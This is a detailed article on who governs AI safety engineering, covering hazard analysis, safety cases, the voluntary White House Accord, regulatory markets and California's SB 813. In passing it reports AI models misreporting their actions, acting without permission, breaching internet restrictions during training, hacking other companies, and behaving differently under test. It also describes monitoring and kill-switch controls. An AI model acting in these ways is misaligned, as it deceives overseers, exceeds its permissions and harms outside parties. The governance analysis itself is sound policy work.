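# Multi-stakeholder and local governance of AI safety engineering

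## What AI safety engineering involves and who can govern it

AI safety engineering is the work of finding how an AI system could cause harm, building and testing safeguards, and learning from failures. The companies that develop and operate AI systems do most of it. Governance determines which of these practices a company must follow and who checks that it does. Companies can decide this among themselves, governments can decide it by law, and many arrangements lie in between. For example, a multi-stakeholder body gives a formal role in setting or checking the rules to at least two of these groups: companies, government, civil society, workers and residents. Local authorities (cities, counties and similar governments below the state or national level) also have a role because they buy AI systems and sometimes pass their own rules.

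People who agree that AI needs safety rules still disagree about who should lead. Some would have the companies lead, while others prefer government-approved private verifiers, public authorities, or states and cities. Comparing these views requires a fairly concrete idea of the work to be governed.

### The engineering, followed through one example

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent read, merge and delete customer records to tidy its database. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out, such as editing files or filling in forms, as the law firm Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance* explains.

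The first step is hazard analysis. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to advanced AI. STPA starts from losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned refuse to accept. For the retailer, one loss is the permanent destruction of customer records. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. In this example, the hazard is that the agent can delete records that have no usable backup. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint, which is that the agent must never be able to delete a record that has no usable backup.

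The engineers then map who gives orders to whom and what information comes back, and examine each order for four kinds of failure. For example, the night operator may never give the order to shut the agent down, may give it when stopping does damage, such as halfway through merging two records, or may give it too late. The shutdown may also last the wrong length of time, because someone restarts the agent before anyone has found the fault. Finally, the engineers work out how each failure could arise. The operator might see an alert but believe that only the database manager is allowed to stop the job.

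Each AI in a system may operate exactly as its training shaped it and still contribute to a hazard, a point central to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The method also seems to produce useful results with modest effort. Mylius cites a Google pilot on service reliability in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In the safety frameworks that Mylius reviewed in 2025, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method of finding hazards.

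Safeguards follow from the constraints. The retailer can back up the database nightly, block deletion until a backup exists and have a person approve each deletion. It might also decide that a simpler tool, or no clean-up at all, carries less risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, recommends considering such alternatives for repetitive tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the term "defence in depth" for layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails another may still prevent harm. Safeguards can go out of date. If the retailer's supplier upgrades the model and the agent begins writing its own programs to delete records in bulk, approval of single deletions no longer covers what the agent does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking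 Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses this with a separate constraint: safeguards must match the system's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times, and when they fall behind, someone must strengthen them or restrict the system.

Before release, testers try to make the agent fail. They use standard sets of tasks and red-teaming exercises, in which people or automated systems play the attacker. OpenAI dropped the planned release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests of this kind. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both faults would matter a lot to the retailer. A clean test result is weaker evidence than a bad one because, as Bengio and colleagues note, red teams often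 miss faults and models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, therefore recommends testing throughout a system's life.

Monitoring can detect a breach without stopping it, as a case from September 2026 shows. During training, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the restrictions that were supposed to keep it off the internet. The company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand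 about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, as described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system blocks any further model output from reaching the job, so it works even if the job's own code does not respond to a stop command. This shortens the delay after a decision to intervene, but the system does not make that decision.

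Incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI then investigated and traced the intrusion to its own models, which it had been testing on hacking tasks. Hugging Face could see the break-in, but OpenAI held the records that explained it. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need developers and operators to provide logs of the agent's activity, documents and change records for the system, and information about the tools the agent could use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that gathering reports does not in itself reduce risk. Somebody also has to work out the causes of incidents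 and change the practices that allowed them.

### The safety case

A company that has done all this still has to persuade someone that the result is good enough. It does this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

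*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objective, argument and evidence. For the retailer, the scope might be one agent, with named permissions, working on one database. The objective might be to keep the yearly chance of permanently losing more than a hundred records below some figure. The argument would be that the agent cannot delete a record without a backup, and that staff can restore any backup within a day. The evidence would include test results, permission settings and records of practice restorations. The reader of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The argument must concern outcomes rather than process, because a company could truthfully say that it had tested a dangerous system with the best available methods.

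Critics of safety cases think they give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. AI companies have nonetheless begun to rely on them, so it is important who approves them. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

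### Five jobs and the people who might do them

Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, list the functions of regulation as making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions. For safety engineering it helps to divide the work slightly differently, into five jobs that any arrangement must assign to somebody:

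- writing the standard, the specification against which others can check a company (agents may delete only records that have a backup);
- checking compliance (does the retailer's agent really lack that permission?);
- punishing breaches;
- investigating incidents;
- revising the standard when incidents or new capabilities show that it falls short.

Investigation should be separate from punishment because the two can conflict. An engineer who expects an investigation to lead to a fine has a reason to withhold logs.

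Companies know their own systems best and can change them the same day, but they lack independence. Abbott and Snidal observe that businesses in general must attend mainly to profit and tend to oppose rules that threaten it. An industry body also cannot bind a company that declines to join, or a person running a freely downloadable model on their own machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) regards this limit as the defining weakness of self-regulation. Regulators, by contrast, can demand records from everyone within their jurisdiction and impose fines on them, but Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers and operators test and monitor their systems.

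Auditors bring an outside perspective and experience of many clients, but they see only what a contract or a law entitles them to see, and the company they audit often pays them. Civil society groups are more independent and can rouse public opinion, but they have little money or managerial capacity. Abbott and Snidal caution that these groups may also favour donors and vocal activists over other stakeholders.

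Workers are often the first to know that a safeguard is documented but not carried out. The retailer's database staff, for example, know whether anyone has ever restored a backup. Workers can rarely compel a change, and they may lose their jobs for speaking up, so some governance frameworks protect whistleblowers. Local authorities know how schools, employers and their own offices use a system, and residents can reach them easily. But few local authorities have specialist engineers, and a city has little power over a developer on another continent.

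Abbott and Snidal studied voluntary labour, human-rights and environmental schemes for international business, and concluded that no single group had all the expertise, operational capacity, independence and representativeness that regulation needs. Schemes uniting firms, campaigners and states looked best in theory, but they were scarce, and some were temporary or weak, because mutual suspicion made bargaining difficult and governments did little to steer them.

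Each of the four views has a working model or a detailed proposal behind it. The voluntary White House Accord, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, leaves the lead with the six AI companies that accepted it in September 2026. California's SB 813 provides for private auditors that the state designates as competent to assess AI risks. Earlier, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposed private regulators that write requirements, monitor companies and penalise violations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds competition between such bodies as a way to discover better methods. The European Union's Code of Practice helps companies meet duties set by a public law, and New York City's hiring-audit law is a local rule. The table simplifies each view, and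 actual proposals mix them.

| Job | Companies lead | Approved private verifiers lead | Public authorities lead | States and cities lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Companies, jointly or through an industry body | Verifiers, within goals that government sets | Government sets the duty; companies and outside groups help with the detail | State legislature or city council |
| Check compliance | Company staff and auditors they hire | Verifiers | Regulator, with outside evaluators | State or city agency, or auditors that local law requires |
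| Punish breaches | Customers, partners and fellow members | Verifiers penalise companies; government can remove a verifier's approval | Regulator and courts | State or city agency and courts |
| Investigate incidents | The company involved | Verifiers | Regulator | State or city agency, within its territory |
| Revise the standard | Companies | Verifiers, in competition | Government, after consultation | State legislature or city council |

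### Three meanings of "worked"

Supporters of every view can point to arrangements that they say have worked, but "worked" can mean three different things. It can mean that companies complied with the rule, that practices such as hazard analysis, safeguards or testing improved, or that the arrangement reduced harm, so that fewer people suffered losses or their losses were smaller.

A rule might require the retailer to have a person approve every deletion. If that person receives 600 requests a day and approves them all unread, the agent will destroy as many good records as it did before. A year later, the logs would still show an approval for every deletion, and an auditor would report full compliance.

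A written rule may not ensure the practice it describes. In August 2026 OpenAI said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The breach with the delay of two and a half hours followed in September. Harm can also decrease for reasons unrelated to any rule, such as companies switching to a more reliable model.

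The retailer can count its lost records every month, but disasters are too rare to measure their risk this way. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which a system's risk becomes unacceptable when its yearly probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. If the risk is constant and systems fail independently, an observer would need about 3 ÷ 0.0000001, or 30 million, system-years without such an event to be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below that threshold.

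Much higher risks are hard to measure too. If an industry averages one disaster every 20 years and a new rule halves that rate, the chance of five years without a disaster rises from about 78% to 88%. Five such years are likely either way, so they are very weak evidence of whether the rule had any effect.

Researchers therefore rely on smaller accidents, near misses and inspection results. These are informative only to the extent that they share causes with disasters. Counts of them can also mislead, because a new duty to report incidents may raise the recorded number while the true number falls. Even this evidence is thin for AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the new laws in Europe, South Korea and California were too recent to assess in detail how they had affected company practices or actual harm. Older hazardous industries have longer records and more accidents to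 count.

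## The case for companies policing themselves

Supporters of self-regulation, in which companies write and police their own rules, usually begin by arguing that companies know their own systems better than outsiders do. President Trump made this argument on 29 September 2026, after a lunch with AI executives at the White House. He told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

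They also argue that companies can act faster than Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that advances in AI had made the ideas in an earlier House report on it obsolete, and that consensus in Congress was "elusive". OpenAI had halted the release of a new model the day before because of its own safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

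Self-interest is another argument for self-policing. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" and that the companies would be "policing each other". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told reporters that developers were "moving together as one" and that safety and innovation did not conflict.

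The argument from knowledge is weaker if nobody acts on what the engineers know. According to New York Times reporting that Duball summarises, staff at OpenAI raised concerns about the security of its models months before those models broke into Hugging Face, but the company ignored their warnings. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

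### Shared reputation and free-riding

Rivals have a reason to police each other because most customers and voters cannot tell one developer's safeguards from another's. If one company's model causes a disaster, the public may come to distrust every developer, and legislators may restrict all of them. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026, when the political pressure after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face brought its rivals' leaders to the White House too. The example is imperfect because Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes.

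A hypothetical example shows how far this motive goes. Suppose each of six developers can spend $50 million a year on a precaution that lowers that developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster would cost the developer that caused it $3 billion and each of the other five $1 billion. On average, the precaution saves the developer that takes it $30 million a year (1% of $3 billion), less than it costs. But it also saves the other five $10 million each, so the industry as a whole saves $80 million a year for $50 million.

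| Yearly result for one company, in $ million | Saving from its own precaution | Saving from the others' precautions | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company takes the precaution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All six take it | 30 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Five take it: result for the one that does not | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Five take it: result for each of the others | 30 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

All six companies do better when everyone is careful than when nobody is. But each does even better when only the others are careful, which economists call free-riding. Dropping out raises a company's gain from $30 million to $50 million, so a penalty of more than $20 million a year would keep it in, provided the penalty was certain.

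The others have a reason to impose that penalty, because each loses $10 million a year when one company drops out. But if checking on one company costs $15 million a year, no rival will do it alone, while five rivals sharing the bill would pay $3 million each and come out ahead. This is the best argument for a joint scheme over informal pressure. Its members would need a way to find out who has dropped out and a way to penalize that company.

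Companies have less motive to police one another when the public can tell them apart. A disaster at one developer might then send its customers to a competitor, and a competitor that expects to gain from a disaster has little reason to prevent it.

The motive also doesn't cover harm to people outside the industry. Suppose the same disaster would cost the public $20 billion. Another precaution, costing $100 million and again cutting the risk by one percentage point, would save the six companies a total of $80 million and the public $200 million. Even if the companies policed each other perfectly, they would decline the precaution if they cared only about their own losses. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center similarly accuses real developers of racing each other into unsafe decisions at the American public's expense. His remedy, which Duball quotes, includes legal liability and regulation.

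### The White House Accord

The September lunch produced the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the lunch. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch and Huang gathered support for it. Rival companies went from a first conversation to a signed text in about a week, which is good evidence for the argument from speed.

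Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In a later post, which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to the controls. That is somewhat overstated, because Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, whose companies also build AI models, attended the lunch but did not sign.

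The text, which ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, sets out four measures for each company:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
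- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The OpenAI breach of September 2026 shows how these measures are supposed to work together. Monitoring, part of the first measure, caught the model. An internal checking team would ask why the run did not then stop automatically, an external auditor would test whether the repair worked, and both would report to the board committee.

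Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, describes outside experts embedded in the development process with the power to blow the whistle. The third measure, as worded, provides only for independent assessments and leaves the power to act on them with the company.

The commitment is also softer than much of the news coverage suggested. The text says the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four measures. A former official at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that "believe" and "should" are unfalsifiable. The former official says a government lawyer would strike both words from any CFIUS agreement. The firmer word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards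 and best practices, though the closing lines add that the companies "are committed to doing this".

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The Accord has no legal force, although its signatories accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The September text contained no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, according to a White House statement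 quoted by the broadcaster CNA. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

The order of these dates is a little odd, because the companies can hire their auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to check against. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also seems to let each company write its own. If so, an auditor could confirm only that a company follows its own rules, however weak.

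### Who would write a common standard?

In June 2026, when leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met AI executives at Evian in France, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". The companies had a commercial interest in common rules, since a single set is cheaper to follow than many. But they were not asking governments to stay away. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

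Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the proposal with two changes. The first is to bring government and civil society into the process. Industry bodies are used to writing technical standards, for example on how AI agents communicate with each other, which seldom address the effects on people who depend on the technology. The second is enforcement. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted in the financial markets. National regulators likewise enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Brookings' own proposal has little on safety engineering because much of it concerns competition, such as fair access to computing power, but the case for enforcement does not depend on that focus.

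The industry also has its own body, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for discussion and action on AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it after making voluntary pledges to the Biden White House in 2023, according to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement under which its member companies share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps engineers and gives members some of the knowledge about one another that policing requires, but sharing a warning about a flaw is very different from judging whether a fellow member has been careless. The Forum's members also don't fully match the Accord's signatories, since Microsoft helped found the Forum but has not signed the Accord.

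### What the Accord assigns and what it leaves open

The Accord devotes three of its four measures to checking compliance, more than to any of the other four jobs that an arrangement must assign. But the company hires the auditor, so it may get a more lenient one. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four measures gives the other signatories a right to see them. A company that wanted to police its rivals, as Trump expects, would therefore have trouble learning whether they had complied.

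The companies are responsible for writing the standard at their regular meetings and updating it there as models become more capable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Revisions could be quick, but residents, workers and outside researchers have no seat at the meetings, and no incident automatically triggers a revision.

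The Accord only partly assigns responsibility for investigation. The internal team and the board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, which presumably requires finding the causes, but they have no duty to tell anyone outside the company what they find. Hugging Face, which is not a signatory, could not have used the Accord to obtain the OpenAI records that explained the attack on its systems.

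The remaining job is punishing breaches, which the Accord assigns to nobody. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The former CFIUS official compares the Accord with CFIUS agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and adds that nothing in the Accord changes the companies' commercial incentives. Sanger compares AI with other dangerous products, pointing out that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies are free to define the scope of their own oversight.

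Trump answered that "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI. Existing law does cover some conduct, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, but such lawsuits come after the harm. A company could also break the Accord without breaking any law, for instance by never hiring an auditor.

Companies that break their commitments under the Accord risk embarrassment, which is a penalty of sorts. Six named companies have accepted public dates, and journalists can easily check in January whether each has an auditor, but they will find it much harder to learn whether the auditor was thorough or whether the company ignored the findings. The threat of embarrassment therefore works best for the requirements that are easy to check, such as having an auditor, and these matter least to safety.

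Defenders reply that the Accord is only a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" but finds that it leaves other questions unanswered. This defense has some merit. Rivals who would have argued for months over a detailed treaty agreed on a one-page text within a week and accepted dates nine weeks later. If legislators eventually write a law, they can build on working audit teams and board committees.

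The reply depends on a second step following the first. The 2023 pledges were also a stopgap, which the companies intended to last until regulation covering the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). President Biden followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that their drafters knew in 2023 that voluntary promises would not be enough, and that the federal government will need to act again. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress is deadlocked. For now the companies can tighten the Accord among themselves, as they did in December, but a signatory that misses its deadlines faces no stated penalty.

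## The case for private verifiers approved by government

The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and decide what to do about the auditor's findings. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic suggest keeping private verifiers but making them answer to government. They call this a regulatory market and propose it as a remedy for two weaknesses in existing AI rules.

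One technical weakness is that few AI rules are anywhere near as exact as Canada's toy regulations, under which a doll fails if its fabric catches fire within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds. AI rules may require a system to be "robust" or "fair", but an engineer cannot test for either until somebody decides what to measure.

The other weakness is a lack of democratic control. Governments tend to leave such decisions to industry standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will adopt the standards. That was fine for riverboat boilers, because everybody agreed that the goal was to prevent explosions. But AI standards also involve choices about how much risk the public should accept in exchange for more capable products, and Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should make those choices.

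### How a regulatory market would work

The proposal has five steps:

1. Government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which later proposals call verifiers, apply for licences. Each must show that its methods achieve the outcome, and government licenses several so that they compete.
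3. Government obliges every company in the field to buy the services of a licensed verifier, and authorises verifiers to impose requirements and collect fines.
4. Each company chooses a verifier by cost and efficiency, and can switch to another.
5. Government measures the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients fall short.

For self-driving cars, one verifier might demand data from every vehicle and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, while another might find a cheaper method. Government does not need to know which method is better as long as it can count the crashes among each verifier's clients. Clark and Hadfield distinguished the idea from self-regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) on the grounds that the companies never set the goal.

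Verifiers are supposed to compete on price and not on leniency, because a verifier that lets safety decline will lose its licence. This works only if government can measure the outcome. Crashes are easy to count, but Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI is a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and there are few such incidents to count. They propose that government appoint experts to license red-teaming companies. A company's tests would have to justify "high confidence" that a model does not help non-state groups to produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and would raise the standard as methods improved.

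Government would still have to judge methods for catastrophic risks, so it would need people who understand those methods. A shortage of such people in government is one reason for the proposal. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would have to recruit some, but they expect its task to be easier because it might oversee five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 companies.

That saving mostly disappears for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies develop. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition between verifiers is difficult to sustain when there are only two or three companies to regulate, and six would not be many either. If three verifiers shared six developers equally, a verifier would lose half its clients if one developer left, so it would have a strong reason to avoid displeasing either of them. Government would also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence, because the other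 two would suddenly have to take on its clients. Hadfield and Clark hope that verifiers will work in many countries, but that would not add many frontier developers. The scheme seems better suited to self-driving cars or hiring software, where verifiers could share a larger pool of companies and there are more failures to count.

Advocates of private verifiers cite cases of government neglect as warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, government inspectors repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight practices were inadequate. A regulatory market would need a government that keeps funding supervision even in years when nothing goes wrong.

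### When careful verification pays

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is earning more. The model has 50 verifiers and 50 AI companies. Each verifier decides whether to be careful, which means paying for good tools and staff, or careless, which costs nothing but detects nothing. After seeing this choice, pairs of companies race to bring a new AI capability to market, and each company decides whether to take safety precautions.

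The companies' payoffs depend on six quantities:

- B/W is the prize for winning, B, averaged over the time W that safe development takes;
- c is the cost of precautions;
- s is the speed of a company that skips precautions, relative to a safe one;
- p is the chance that an unsafe winner avoids a disaster, which would wipe out its prize;
- d is the chance that the verifier catches an unsafe company;
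- φ is the speed to which the verifier then slows that company, as a fraction of the safe speed.

| Average payoff to a company | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | B/2W − c | d × 1/(1 + φ) × B/W − c |
| Skips precautions | (1 − d) × p × s × B/W + d × φ/(1 + φ) × B/W | (1 − d²) × p × s × B/2W |

Two safe companies each win half the time. An unsafe company that escapes detection beats a safe rival and collects the prize sooner, unless a disaster occurs. If the verifier catches the unsafe company, the safe rival will probably win. The last formula assumes that two unsafe companies get nothing if the verifier catches both.

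An example with invented numbers shows how much the verifier matters. Let B/W be 20, c be 1, s be 1.5 and p be 0.5, and let φ be 0, so that a company stops completely when the verifier catches it. A careful verifier catches 80% of unsafe companies.

| Average payoff to a company | Careless verifier, rival safe | Careless verifier, rival unsafe | Careful verifier, rival safe | Careful verifier, rival unsafe |
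|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 9 | −1 | 9 | 15 |
| Skips precautions | 15 | 7.5 | 3 | 2.7 |

Under a careless verifier, a company earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip them and earn 7.5 each, although they would earn 9 each if both were safe. With these numbers, once the verifier is careful enough to catch more than 40% of unsafe companies, a company always earns more by taking precautions. Bova and colleagues consider the detection rate a crucial measure of whether a regulatory market is healthy.

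The harder problem is getting verifiers to be careful. Suppose that, for each company, careful work costs a verifier 1 and government pays 3. If government pays careful and careless verifiers alike, a careful one keeps 2 and a careless one keeps 3, so carelessness spreads.

Government could instead pay verifiers only when they catch an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive. But companies behave safely when they face a careful verifier, so the careful verifier catches nobody and loses 1, while a careless one breaks even.

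The paper's main result is that a "vigilant" incentive works better. Government pays every verifier except those it catches missing unsafe behaviour they should have detected. A careful verifier then keeps 2, and a careless one whose failure is discovered gets nothing. But government has to discover enough of the failures. If it discovered only a quarter of them, a careless verifier would expect 2.25, again more than a careful one.

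Bova and colleagues also find that the payments should not be too generous, because strict verifiers slow companies down even when the risks are low. The exception is when a disaster would greatly harm outsiders. In their simulations, regulatory markets balanced these concerns better than direct government regulation did.

These results come from a simplified model. The companies' payoffs include only their own losses, so the example needed a 50% chance of disaster to make unsafe racing bad for them. If the payoffs also included harm to the public, precautions would be worth taking at much lower risks. The model also matches companies with verifiers instead of letting companies choose. Verifiers in the model become lax to save money, but in a real market a lax verifier might also attract more clients, so the danger could be greater than the model implies.

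### How California's bill lost its immunity

California was the first state to turn a version of this idea into law, though the bill changed a lot before it passed. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. Under the March version, the state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be voluntary, but nobody could successfully sue over injuries or property damage from a certified system unless the misconduct was intentional.

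The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 29 April, is very critical of this immunity. It gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the vehicles on public streets anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not hold the company or the developer liable. Companies would have little reason to do more than certification required. They would even have reason not to look for dangers in a certified product, because what they found might later help to prove intent.

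The committee also feared a "race to the bottom" in which MROs lowered their standards to attract clients. The attorney general could withdraw a designation, but the bill provided little for monitoring. It also required the attorney general to designate at least one MRO and barred any changes to an MRO's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become an MRO itself and estimated that only a few organisations were qualified.

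Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, added that the immunity was unnecessary. If an MRO wrote good standards, a company that met them could already use this in court to show it had been careful. If the standards were poor, injured people should not lose their rights because of them.

In response to these concerns, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. The committee then approved the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee held it back in May 2025, and McNerney revived it with amendments in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

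By June 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) gives no reason for the removal. In July McNerney accepted a weaker clause on lawsuits, a change the committee's analysis attributes only to "stakeholder feedback".

The June version also proposed a seven-member state commission, with seats for companies, academia, civil society and workers. The commission would have written two levels of standards: a minimum for complying with state law and an advanced level for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final text contains neither the commission nor the two levels. It passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate with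 no votes against, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

### What the new laws require

SB 813 now requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which AI auditors qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them, whether it has the technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the company it assesses. An applicant must also describe the tests and methods it proposes to use.

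The assessed company may pay the IVO at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and must consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, failures to follow standards, weak cybersecurity and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity.

Working groups will advise the agency on standards and criteria, and the agency must report their findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate", but they have no guaranteed place in the groups. This is a much weaker role than the seats on the proposed commission.

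Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's methods and discloses relevant changes in its governance and funding. It does not have to include audit findings. The 2025 bill would have required annual reports on certifications and on how adequate companies' safety measures were.

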